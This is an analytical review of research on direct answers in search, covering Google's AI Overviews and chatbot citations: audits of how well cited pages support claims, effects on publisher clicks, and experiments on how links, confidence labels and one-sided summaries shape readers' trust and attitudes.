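Some researchers object to direct answers even when they are correct. In *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021), Potthast, Hagen and Stein trace how search engines went from compiling sources to recommending one source and then extracting an answer from it. They accept that users seem to prefer direct answers, but argue that the disadvantages for both users and developers are greater than one might expect. "The answer to most questions is 'It depends,'" Hagen told MIT Technology Review. Stein added that even perfect technology wouldn't give perfect answers,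 because the world is complex and people stop thinking about that when they see a direct answer.

*Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) mainly criticises proposals to build search around language models, but it treats featured snippets as an early step in that direction. Part of its argument is that language models do no reasoning. That claim has held up poorly, but the paper's other objections don't depend on it.

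An answer seems final and can endorse a false assumption in the question. In 2021, when someone asked Google for the ugliest language in India, a snippet gave the answer as Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Shah and Bender thought a search engine should challenge such a question. Language models are better than snippets at challenging false assumptions, but they still accept some. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested models on 100 health questions that contained false assumptions. GPT-5, released in 2025, explicitly addressed at least one false assumption in 88% of cases but went along with at least one in 73%, so it must have done both in at least 61%.

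Shah and Bender also object that a single answer hides the range of sources. Someone who faces eviction and asks "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" might find government offices, religious and secular charities, and companies that prey on people in trouble. A list lets that person learn what kinds of help exist and compare them. The right number for a 24-hour advice nurse in the US depends on the caller's hospital or insurer. A list at least shows which organisation each number belongs to, so a caller may notice that they need the one for their own hospital or insurer.

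Bender extended the argument in *Information literacy and chatbots as search* (2024), arguing that a system that is right 95% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will trust it more and check it less. In 100 answers, the better system makes 5 errors and the worse one makes 50, so users of the better system would miss more errors only if they were over ten times as likely to leave an answer unchecked. For that to happen, users of the worse system would have to check more than nine answers in ten.

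Her point about learning is stronger. Someone with a medical question might see links to a university hospital, WebMD, the television doctor Dr. Oz and a patients' forum. That person learns which sources to trust by comparing them over time. If a machine supplies the answer, the person loses this practice, even when the answer is correct.

None of this applies well to simple lookups, such as the height of Mount Fuji. Shah and Bender accept that direct answers suit these, and Bender uses a voice assistant to convert units in recipes. Sullivan described asking aloud, with the fridge open, whether guinea pigs can eat grapes. Some "it depends" questions also have a good direct answer once the search engine has the detail they depend on. By 2018, Google let people who asked how to set up call forwarding choose their phone company and see the matching snippet. The same approach would work for the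 advice nurse question but not the reptile one, because people weigh the pros and cons of keeping a reptile differently.

In *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*, Wu, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) tested how users respond to direct answers. They gave 30 people 20 questions each, half of them simple factual ones, and tracked their eye movements on the results pages. Every page had ten ordinary results, and some also had one or five direct answers above them. The researchers varied whether the first direct answer was useful.

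| Direct answers shown | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Average time (seconds) | Searches without a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 104 | 1.7% |
| One, useful | 4.51 | 86 | 14.2% |
| One, useless | 4.43 | 89 | 5.0% |
| Five, first useful | 4.56 | 82 | 12.5% |
| Five, first useless | 4.32 | 92 | 9.2% |

The layout had a statistically significant overall effect on satisfaction, but no two layouts differed significantly on this measure. People's ratings of their own success did not differ significantly between layouts either. The time that direct answers save is a stronger argument for them. Satisfaction was no lower with one useless answer than with none, so satisfaction ratings are a poor guide to whether an answer helped.

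The experiment also gives little support to the idea that people want only one answer. When Wu and colleagues offered five answers that participants had to click through, about half read all five. Stein told MIT Technology Review that people who never look at the second page of Google's results won't want to read different arguments. The experiment may not have tested this, because the five answers didn't necessarily represent opposing views. Participants were also paid to find information and might be less patient at home. Still, their behaviour suggests that a search engine could show several answers about reptiles without driving people away.

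## AI Overviews and chat answers: one written answer for many readers

A featured snippet quotes one publisher, but Google generates the text of AI Overviews itself. AI Overviews are the largest current test of whether direct answers concentrate epistemic authority. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT also write a single answer, sometimes without citing a source.

### Checking 98,020 claims

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested whether the summaries match the pages they cite. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches from a US server, using a fresh browser each time so that earlier searches couldn't affect the results. Google returned an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. Every overview cited at least one page, with a median of eight, so the main problem to look for was cited pages that don't support the answer.

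The researchers checked the summaries in three steps:

1. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, divided each summary into single facts that made sense on their own. It turned a short summary about the 2026 NFL draft into 13 claims, covering such things as the dates, the city and the television channels.
2. Software downloaded the text of the cited pages, apart from those on social media and video sites.
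3. The same model compared each claim with all the downloaded pages for that summary and gave it one of five labels.

One summary described Artemis II, NASA's 2026 Moon mission, as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. The cited material explained that the spacecraft would not "even go into lunar orbit" and would loop around the Moon instead, so the model labelled the claim incorrect. Different pages would have led to a different label:

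| What the cited pages might have contained | Label | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the crew would orbit the Moon | Clear | 84.6% |
| A statement that the crew would travel around the Moon, with no mention of an orbit | Vague | 4.4% |
| An orbit on one page and a flyby on another | Ambiguous | 1.4% |
| Only a statement that the spacecraft would not enter orbit | Incorrect | 2.7% |
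| Nothing about the route | Omitted | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues counted both clear and vague claims as supported. By that count, 89.0% of claims were supported and 11.0% were not. Most of the unsupported claims were facts that none of the cited pages mentioned.

The failures clustered in some summaries. A typical summary made 12 claims, and if each had an independent 11% chance of failing, about a quarter of such summaries would have had no failures. But 41.9% had none, and 2.7% had support for fewer than half their claims. A reader who finds one unsupported claim in a summary therefore has reason to doubt the rest.

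Support was highest for health (94.8%) and politics (93.7%). This is reassuring because mistakes on these subjects can do more harm than mistakes about sport, although Google has withdrawn some health summaries after criticism. Half of the searches were about sport, so the overall figure may not match what people usually see.

### How far to trust the checker

The researchers also tested the software they used to extract claims. Two people reviewed the 1,379 claims it had extracted from 100 summaries and found only 24 that were badly extracted. But it had missed another 273 facts, or about one in six, and nobody knows whether the cited pages supported those as often as the extracted claims.

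The two reviewers then checked 100 of the model's labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. Both errors favored Google. The reviewers found no errors among the 60 labels that recorded a failure, though a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 5%. They judged each claim against the pages the model had matched to it, but the model had been instructed to match no pages to omitted claims, which made up most of the failures. It is therefore unclear how thoroughly the reviewers searched the cited pages for those claims.

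The larger problem is that the software couldn't read YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, which received 14.2% of the citations. If those sites supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the summaries that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Some pages had also changed before the software downloaded them. Only 48.2% of claims about climate had support, mainly because people had searched for weather forecasts, whose figures were out of date within hours.

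The real rate of unsupported claims in this sample is therefore probably between 5% and 11%. Even 5% falls short of Google's stated aim of showing only supported information, though it is much better than earlier systems managed. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 audit of four AI search engines in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements.

A supported claim can still be false. The snippet that listed presidents as members of the Ku Klux Klan copied its source accurately, so this method would have labelled its claims "clear". An omitted claim may be true but lack a source.

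### Many sources, one writer

AI Overviews do not concentrate authority in every respect. Xu and colleagues found that they rely on a wider range of websites than ordinary results do. The five most cited sites received 20.0% of citations in the summaries, while the top five sites on the first page of results received 47.0% of the links. YouTube was the most cited site in AI Overviews, followed by Wikipedia, Facebook, Instagram and USA Today.

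This comparison probably makes the summaries look better than it should. The researchers counted about 32 links per results page, far more than the usual ten, and half of them led to social media, video and forum sites. The count apparently included the boxes of videos and posts that Google places among the main results. A reader who looks only at the main results would see less of YouTube and Facebook than the 47.0% suggests.

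The evidence on credibility has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and public ratings of news sites. Pages cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all first-page links. But the top three links scored 0.75 and the pages cited in summaries on the same searches scored 0.74, so the summaries' sources were no more credible than the first results a reader would see.

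Almost 30% of the websites cited in a typical summary did not appear on the first page of results. Google says the summaries draw on top web results, but Xu and colleagues concluded that Google must choose these sources differently. Query fan-out, in which Google also runs related searches, may explain part of this. The extra sites were slightly more credible than the others, but users can't tell why Google chose those sites because they never see the related searches.

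A long list of websites can also make an answer look better supported than it is. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited in reply to 712 questions. A detection program classified about 16% of the readable pages as AI-generated. The program missed nearly a third of the articles in a test set of suspected AI-written news, so the true share may be higher. In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that AI Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones at the same search rank. AI-written pages can be accurate, but if similar models wrote several of them from the same material, their agreement would carry little weight under Goldman's test.

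Huang and colleagues found that summaries also use their sources unevenly. They divided the summaries into single facts and estimated how many each cited page supported. In AI Overviews, Wikipedia supported 5.4 percentage points more of the facts than the average source for the same answer, and social media and forum pages supported 22.1 points fewer. Google may be right to rely less on a forum post than on an encyclopedia, but a reader who sees Reddit among the links might wrongly assume that its users' views shaped the answer.

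### When Google chooses to answer

Google also decides which searches get a summary. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 64.7% of searches phrased as questions produced one, compared with 9.5% of other searches. The rate was 84.3% for searches beginning with "how" and 47.9% for those beginning with "who".

Only 7.5% of searches about politics produced an AI Overview, compared with 26.6% for health and 13.7% overall. Google has said that it limits summaries on "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics", but it doesn't publish the criteria. Xu and colleagues regard the low rate for politics as a sign of undisclosed editorial choices. Caution is a plausible explanation, but beauty and fashion, which few people would call sensitive, had an even lower rate of 3.5%. The way people phrase their searches probably accounts for some of the difference.

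Whatever the reason, Google wrote its own answer for only a small share of the political searches, which weakens the charge that it acts as an arbiter of political truth. Outsiders can't tell how long this will last, because Google could change the criteria without notice.

### Fewer hedges

Summaries also affect how certain a claim sounds. Huang and colleagues put 11,000 real search queries to several systems and counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the words in answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, without web access. The share fell to 1.5% when the same model could search the web, and was 1.0% in Google's AI Overviews.

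The reported drop in hedging of up to 60% compares AI Overviews with another company's model, not with the cited pages, so it doesn't measure how much of its sources' doubt Google removes. AI Overviews also had shorter sentences, which may leave less room for qualifications. Comparing the two GPT-4o-mini figures is fairer, and there the drop was 40%.

Words such as "always" and "never" were half as common in AI Overviews as in answers from GPT-4o-mini without search, so Huang and colleagues' further claim that search preserved the language of confidence is too strong. Hedges fell even more, which raised the ratio of certain to tentative words from 0.39 to 0.49. More worryingly, both Google's summaries and GPT-4o-mini with search drew more heavily on pages that used confident words. If one page warns that the evidence on acetaminophen is mixed and another calls it definitely safe, a summary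 that relies more on the second will sound more certain than the evidence justifies, even if it quotes that page correctly.

### What happens to clicks

Readers could correct for all this by opening the sources. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a field experiment to find out how the summaries affect clicks. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google on desktop computers, and asked them to install a Chrome extension for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups:

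- 396 people used Google as normal.
- 374 people saw Google's results with the AI Overviews removed and the other results moved up to fill the gap.
- 295 people had every search redirected to Google's conversational AI Mode.

Google produced or would have produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches, three times the rate Xu and colleagues found for trending searches and probably closer to most people's experience. On those searches, people clicked through to other websites an average of 0.38 times if they saw the summary and 0.61 times if they didn't. With the summary, 72% of these searches led to no outside website, compared with 54% without it. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that would never have had a summary, which suggests that the summaries caused the difference.

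The effect occurred only when the summary was at the top of the page, which was more than 80% of the time. When the summary appeared lower down, people averaged 0.68 clicks with it and 0.69 without it. Google chose the position, so this result may partly reflect the kinds of question for which it places summaries lower down.

Convenience may explain much of the drop in clicks, so fewer clicks don't prove that people believed the summary. Someone who looks up a kick-off time has no reason to visit another site once the summary gives it. If misplaced trust were the main cause, hiding the summaries should have increased clicks much more among people who trusted AI-generated information. It added 0.27 clicks per search for people with high trust and 0.19 for everyone else, but this difference was not statistically significant.

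People who saw the summaries were no more satisfied with Google than people who didn't. They said information was no easier to find and rated its quality about the same. These results are from a preliminary draft, but they undercut the argument that AI Overviews help users enough to make up for seeing fewer sources. Xu and colleagues also found display advertising on at least half of the cited pages, and publishers earn less from it when fewer people visit.

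The AI Mode group's results are harder to interpret because many of its members dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get ordinary results back. Those who stayed clicked 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google normally, and were less satisfied. At least in early 2026, many people resisted having every search turned into a conversation.

### Whether this concentrates authority

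Defenders of AI Overviews can point out that ranking already gave Google great power over what people read, and Agarwal and Sen's data support them. On searches where a summary would have topped the page, the first-ranked link received 0.23 clicks per search out of a total of 0.60 when the extension hid the summary, and 0.12 out of 0.32 when people saw it. The top link's share was about 38% either way, so the summary didn't make the remaining clicks more concentrated on the top link.

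It removed almost half of them, and as a result many people now read only Google's wording when they would once have read a hospital's or a newspaper's.

Competition is a second defence, since no single company chooses the sources for everyone who uses AI search. People who distrust Google have a real alternative in ChatGPT or Perplexity. The overlaps that Huang and colleagues report imply that AI Overviews and GPT-4o-mini with search shared only about 39 of their 100 most cited websites. AI Overviews shared about 52 with a Perplexity search system and about 81 with Google's ordinary results.

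But Google still dominates search, and competition improves accuracy only if people notice mistakes and switch. Over 95% of the people in Agarwal and Sen's first two groups either noticed no change to their search results or weren't sure, even though half of them had lost the summaries. Such readers are unlikely to notice an unsupported sentence in a summary.

One could also argue that Google has no single answer that would settle a dispute, because its summaries vary so much. Xu and colleagues compared thousands of pairs of results for the same search on different days. When both had an AI Overview, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of links in only 0.24%. On average, 15.7% of the pages cited in either summary were cited in both, which is about two shared pages when each summary has eight links.

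Much of this variation is harmless. Trending searches concern news, which changes daily, and two differently worded summaries may mean the same thing. The researchers didn't measure how often the meaning changed. If it did, two readers could come away disagreeing, each thinking they had seen Google's answer. Google would then be less like a judge, who issues one ruling for everyone, but it would have no less control, because it would still have written both versions.

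On balance, AI Overviews concentrate control over wording in Google, which already had enormous reach. The evidence that they also concentrate the choice of sources is weak, and may even point the other way. Whether people give Google's summaries more authority than they gave its links depends on how much they believe the summaries. In one experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, AI summaries on mock search pages shifted people's attitudes and support for policies.

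### The missing links of February 2026

A software fault can remove the links that readers use to check an AI Overview. On 4 February 2026, Lily Ray, a search-marketing specialist, posted screenshots of AI Overviews without links. Rajan Patel, Google's vice-president of engineering for Search, replied, "Thanks for flagging, this is a bug and we're working on a fix." *Google AI Overviews Bug Removes Links & Citations* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reported the exchange and noted that the fault didn't affect every user or query.

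Google did not say in its reply how many answers had lost their links. The best available clue comes from SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing software. *Gemini 3 and a Google bug left 1 in 10 AI Overviews* (Khromova, 2026) reports the company's checks of 100,000 US search terms. On 5 January, 0.11% of AI Overviews lacked the panel of sources that usually appears on the right, and on 29 January 10.63% did.

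Some of that tenth of AI Overviews may still have had sources, because the company checked only the panel and ignored links within the text. Google had also made Gemini 3 the standard model for AI Overviews on 27 January, and Khromova acknowledged that the data couldn't separate the new model's effects from the fault's. The search terms were split equally among 20 commercial and consumer subjects, which is unlikely to match what people search for.

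The fault seems to have been gone by mid-March, since every summary Xu and colleagues collected from then on had a citation. While it lasted, readers could not tell whether Google had dropped the links by mistake or on purpose. Google confirmed the mistake only after an outsider noticed it. Links that a company provides voluntarily can disappear without notice, which is one argument for a legal duty such as the UK's rule requiring Google to attribute its AI answers.

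### How often assistants give no source

Chat assistants omit sources more often than AI Overviews do, but the rate depends heavily on the question and on how researchers collect the answers. *Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Overviews and the free versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity in June and July 2026. It used questions about mental health in seven languages and added "List your Sources." in half the cases. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) covers questions about news. The most recent figures are in *What Drives AI Citations?* (October 2026), which tracked citations over 90 days. Many of these were to companies' own websites.

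| Study | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 14.5% (ChatGPT) | 7.1% (AI Overviews) | 0.3% |
| *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* | 2.2% (GPT-5) | 1.7% (Gemini 3 Flash), 15.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) | Not reported |
| *What Drives AI Citations?* | 30.8% (ChatGPT) | 15.6% (Gemini) | 95.8% |

The percentages are the shares of answers with no citation. The two figures for Perplexity can't both describe what its users normally see. Perplexity displays a row of source cards with its answers, so 0.3% is more believable, and the higher figure may come from answers collected in a way that lost the links. That is also a reason for caution about the 30.8% for ChatGPT. Nguyen and colleagues' estimate for ChatGPT ranges from 8.2% to 17.1% depending on which of their seven annotators they left out.

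Allaham and Diakopoulos tested ChatGPT with web search switched on, along with Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found no citations in 8.8% of 2,848 answers. The rate was 5.7% for politics and 11.6% for health, where a missing source could do more harm. Language also affects how often sources are missing. Nguyen and colleagues found none in 33% of ChatGPT's answers in Twi, a language of Ghana, 23% of its answers in Japanese, and 30% of AI Overviews in Hindi.

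These rates can change abruptly. Seer Interactive's *Gemini's Citation Usage Decreased by 23pp* reports that the share of Gemini's answers with citations fell from 99% to 76% between mid-February and early March 2026. Seer, a marketing agency, was tracking questions relevant to 20 brands, so the drop may not have affected most users. If the drop was real, it was unannounced, since Seer discovered it from its own records.

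These studies all focus on questions that call for a web search, but in ordinary use assistants usually answer without one. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed chat histories donated by 613 people. ChatGPT searched the web for about 6% of its replies, Grok for 6%, DeepSeek for 5% and Claude for 3%. The histories go back some time and the rates were rising, so the figures for late 2026 are probably higher. Many of the replies made without a search would have needed no source, since people also ask assistants to draft emails or fix code.

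Some factual questions must be among them, though, and for those, getting a source depends on whether the model searches. When Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Turning search on doesn't guarantee a source either. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a chat assistant with search available cited a source in 46.8% of its answers on one set of test questions and 60.6% on another. It never cited one with search off.

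A missing source is not good evidence that an answer is wrong, because a model that answers from its training may still be right. GPT-5.3-chat's answers scored 3.97 out of 5 for factual accuracy on prompts where it chose not to search, compared with 3.50 where it did. The prompts where it searched were probably harder, because its score on them fell to 2.81 with search turned off. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, searching slightly lowered the accuracy score, from 3.41 to 3.29.

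Even an answer with links may not cite every page the model used. Amani and colleagues found claims that matched pages the assistant had retrieved but not cited. A reader could open every link, fail to find the claim and wrongly conclude that the model had made it up.

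## Experiments on what citations do to readers' trust

Few people open the links in AI answers, so the links may matter most for readers who don't open them. A link might make them more careful by reminding them that the answer came from a source and could be wrong. It might also reassure them that somebody has already checked the answer.

Researchers measure three effects of citations on readers. Stated trust is how accurate or believable readers say an answer is. Reliance is whether they accept the answer or act on it. Accuracy of judgement is whether they accept right answers and reject wrong ones. If citations raise trust equally in right and wrong answers, they don't improve readers' accuracy of judgement.

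### Working links and broken ones

In the largest experiment on links, people trusted answers with links more, whether or not the links worked. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers to nine queries, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. Everyone saw the same text, taken from an early version of AI Overviews, but its presentation differed between groups. People rated each answer on seven-point scales, and the trust score averages their ratings for accuracy, believability, lack of bias, completeness and trustworthiness.

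The table compares each presentation with a plain AI answer that had no links:

| What people saw | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| The same text styled as a featured snippet and described as not written by AI | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI answer with links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI answer with coloured highlights for well and poorly supported statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |
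| AI answer with the share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| AI answer with an explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The effect of links on trust was small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings varied). Li and Aral's main analysis treats one person's nine ratings as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. They also ran a stricter test, randomly reshuffling people between groups to see how often chance would produce a difference as large. The effect of links remained statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the 0.04-point advantage of traditional search did not (p = 0.27). Their finding that people trust AI search less than traditional search therefore depends mainly on willingness to share. The traditional version had no link either, unlike a real featured snippet, so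 the experiment doesn't compare AI answers with search results as people normally see them.

To test whether link quality mattered, Li and Aral changed one link in some of the answers shown to the 785 people in the links group. The new link was broken for five of the queries and led to an irrelevant page for two. Each person rated both altered and unaltered answers. The bad link lowered trust by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant, and the data make a fall of much more than 0.05 points unlikely. Because only one link per answer was bad, the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every link were bad.

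One error came from Google itself. Its answer about how governments fight inflation included raising spending and cutting taxes, which fight deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Li and Aral left this answer unchanged, and links still significantly raised people's trust in it.

The highlights had the largest effect on trust. Li and Aral highlighted statements in orange if they had found conflicting evidence online, and in green if the statements had valid references. They conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the model's confidence is high or low, but this seems to be true only of answers with orange highlights alone, which scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. If people saw roughly equal numbers of each, the orange-only answers account for nearly all of the average drop of 0.16, and the two-colour answers barely changed trust. A good warning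 should also lower trust in statements that other sources contradict.

Trusting an answer more because it has links is reasonable only if right answers are more likely than wrong ones to have them. This applies Goldman's test for a second expert to links. AI Overviews fail this test because every summary that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected had at least one citation, even those with claims that the cited pages didn't support.

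Google's defenders could argue that showing sources gives a company a reason to be careful, because readers can catch its mistakes. That argument works well for a newspaper, because all its readers see the same article and one suspicious reader can catch a mistake for everyone. Google's summaries almost never have the same wording twice, so one reader's check helps the next reader much less.

### Random citations

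A smaller experiment seems to show that people do notice bad citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers they could hover over to see the web address.

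The researchers gave some participants relevant citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer. They gave others pages chosen at random from those for earlier participants' questions. ChatGPT had not used any of these pages, and even the relevant ones may not have supported everything it wrote.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came from the first citation. After adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, and only 0.13 points higher than with none. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but they don't report testing that 0.13-point difference directly, and it is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

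Their other conclusion, that people trust random citations less than relevant ones, is hard to reconcile with how rarely participants checked them. Random and relevant citations looked identical until people hovered over a number, which they did on only about 10% of answers. To lower average trust by 0.27 points on their own, those answers would have to score about 2.7 points lower than the rest. The answers with random citations that people checked averaged 7.55, about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Checking a random citation also didn't significantly lower people's trust in later answers.

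Most of the penalty therefore probably has another cause. The 87 people with random citations may have been harder to please than the 110 with relevant ones, or may have asked questions that ChatGPT answered less well. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as independent, so it understates how large such chance differences can be.

If part of the penalty is real, differences in design could explain why Li and Aral found none. Every citation in Ding and colleagues' random group was random, which readers might notice just from the web addresses. Li and Aral changed only one link per answer, and people generally had to click on it to find out it was broken. People may also read more critically when they have chosen the question, especially if they already know something about the subject. Li and Aral's comparison is more reliable because each person rated answers with and without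 a bad link, so differences between people largely cancel out.

Both experiments are consistent with the idea that a citation reassures people mainly by being there, and reduces trust only if somebody looks at it. One of the eight chatbot users interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) described the reassuring effect, saying that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

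### How often people check

Ding and colleagues recorded hovering over citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them. Of the people who saw citations, 42% hovered over at least one. With five citations per answer, 59 of 101 people did so, compared with 24 of 96 people with one citation. Extra citations may have encouraged checking, but they also made accidental hovering more likely. Hovering revealed only an address, so people who hovered may not have compared the answer with the page.

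People who checked an answer tended to trust it less. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of distrust, which is plausible, but people could also have lost trust because of what they found. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because participants chose when to check.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They gave no instructions about the references, but tracked how often the students hovered over them and how often they clicked them. Both rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

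The students were mostly satisfied, with average scores generally above 4 out of 5, even for systems with weak references such as Qwen, whose references the researchers scored lowest for accuracy (2.27 out of 4). Twelve students are too few to establish a rate for the general public. But their task was to judge accuracy, which should have encouraged them to check, so ordinary users probably check less. That would fit Pew's finding that people clicked a link in the AI summary on only 1% of visits to results pages with such a summary. Wikipedia readers seldom click on its references either.

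Li and Aral counted every click on the page, including those on the rating buttons, so their data are harder to interpret. People whose answers had links made about 0.3 more clicks and spent six more seconds per answer. If all the extra clicks were on links, they opened roughly one link for every three answers. The difference shrank as people worked through the nine queries, so curiosity about a new format may explain some of it.

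People describe themselves as more careful than these figures suggest. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 regular chatbot users in the US in May 2025, about 95% said they verified some answers but not all, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. The survey and the click counts can both be accurate, because someone who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully say they check some. Also, the most common way of checking was to look for more information elsewhere online, which wouldn't appear in a count of clicks on references.

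Low rates of checking matter less if people check the answers that most need it. In the survey, 39% said that an important or high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check. Ding and colleagues found no significant difference in checking between political, factual and complex questions, although their study included few complex ones.

### Attitudes after an unsourced summary

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested whether an answer changes people's views on its subject, which ratings of trust don't measure. (They are a different team from the one that audited AI Overviews.) In their preregistered experiment, 2,004 US adults each looked at a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed 12 results in random order, with four describing benefits, four describing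 harms and four neutral.

About four-fifths of participants also saw an AI summary of roughly 100 words. GPT-4o had written it from the same results, under instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. Participants then rated the subject on six-point scales:

| Summary | Average attitude (higher is more favourable) |
|---|---|
| Benefits only | 3.81 |
| None | 3.43 |
| Harms only | 3.05 |

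Each type of summary shifted attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of harms also affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, by about a third of a point each, while summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either. Summaries shifted attitudes somewhat more at the top of the page than in the middle, though when each type was considered separately, this difference was significant only for summaries of harms.

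The summaries added no information to the page, and the search results that contradicted them were still visible. Their influence must therefore have come from selecting, repeating or giving prominence to one side, which a search company can do whenever it writes an answer. About a fifth of participants answered incorrectly when asked whether the page had contained an AI summary. Excluding them hardly changed the findings, but their mistakes suggest that readers don't always notice who wrote what they are reading.

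The summaries had no citations, and the search results around them had invented addresses that readers couldn't click. The experiment shows that an unsourced, deliberately one-sided answer can influence people. It can't establish whether links would have strengthened or weakened that influence, or how much a more balanced summary would have influenced people.

A change in attitude also doesn't mean that people judged badly. A summary of the dangers of raw milk moves readers closer to the advice of health authorities, while a summary of its supposed benefits moves them further from it. Across the four subjects, though, the two kinds of summary changed attitudes by almost the same amount, so people seem to have followed whichever one they saw.

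### Labels for confidence and sources

If people rarely open sources, a search engine could instead label each answer to show how far to trust it. Warren and colleagues tested several such labels on 5,151 regular chatbot users. Each person saw a screenshot of one reply about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some replies were correct and others were badly wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of labetalol five times too high.

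People rated the accuracy of correct replies at 3.78 out of 5, barely higher than the 3.63 they gave incorrect ones. They saw the replies in screenshots with either no label, a few source icons, or one of four signs of high or low confidence, such as a percentage or a sentence saying that plant experts agreed. After allowing for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant differences in accuracy ratings between the labels. People trusted replies with source icons or a simple confidence label slightly more than those with percentages, but often no more than replies without a label.

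Signs of high confidence raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points compared with signs of low confidence, about as much as a correct answer did. The researchers assigned these signs regardless of whether the reply was correct, so the signs were as likely to mislead people as to help them. A label that said "high confidence" mostly when the answer was right could improve people's judgement, but this experiment shows only that such labels influence people, and therefore that bad ones would do harm.

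Another difficulty is that the people interviewed didn't agree on what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the reply was right, and others as the share of the reply that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the reply, so the user didn't need to.

Participants saw screenshots, so they couldn't open the sources, and the source icons couldn't improve their judgement. Once they learned whether the reply was correct, their trust depended mostly on that and no longer on the type of label. But people who search for a drug dose usually aren't told the right answer afterwards, so they may act on their first impression.

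### Making sources easier to check

Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred to see an excerpt from the source instead of only a link, because it took less effort to check. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, developed this idea into a tool for AI answers about scientific research. It lets a reader examine a cited sentence in stages:

1. The tool splits the sentence into separate claims.
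2. For each claim, it counts the passages in the cited papers that support or contradict it.
3. The reader opens the list and reads the passages.
4. A click opens the paper at the relevant passage, with a short explanation of how the passage bears on the claim.
5. If the passage relies on another study, the reader can expand its citation to see excerpts from that study too.

The fifth step would have helped with the snippet about presidents in the Ku Klux Klan, because the page Google quoted had copied its text from another site.

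Fifteen graduate and medical students used the new tool to examine one claim and, for another, a chat program that answers questions about papers. They had ten minutes for each claim, then rewrote it from memory to fit the evidence. A specialist who didn't know which tool they had used graded the rewritten claims. Those written after using the new tool averaged 4.13 for factual correctness and 4.00 for faithfulness to the evidence, compared with 3.07 and 2.87 for the chat program.

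The students also correctly answered 51% of questions about the evidence after using the new tool, compared with 17% after using the chat program. This comparison is less fair because the researchers picked the questions by going through their own tool, a bias they acknowledge.

Unlike the studies of links and labels, this one tested whether people understood the evidence. But Kambhamettu and colleagues told trained readers to examine a single claim for ten minutes, so their study suggests only that easier checking helps people who have already decided to check. Even these readers favoured supporting evidence, as all 15 used the tool's filter to find direct support for the claim and only seven used it to find direct contradictions. They also depended on a language model to sort the passages, though they could read a passage and disagree with how it had been sorted.

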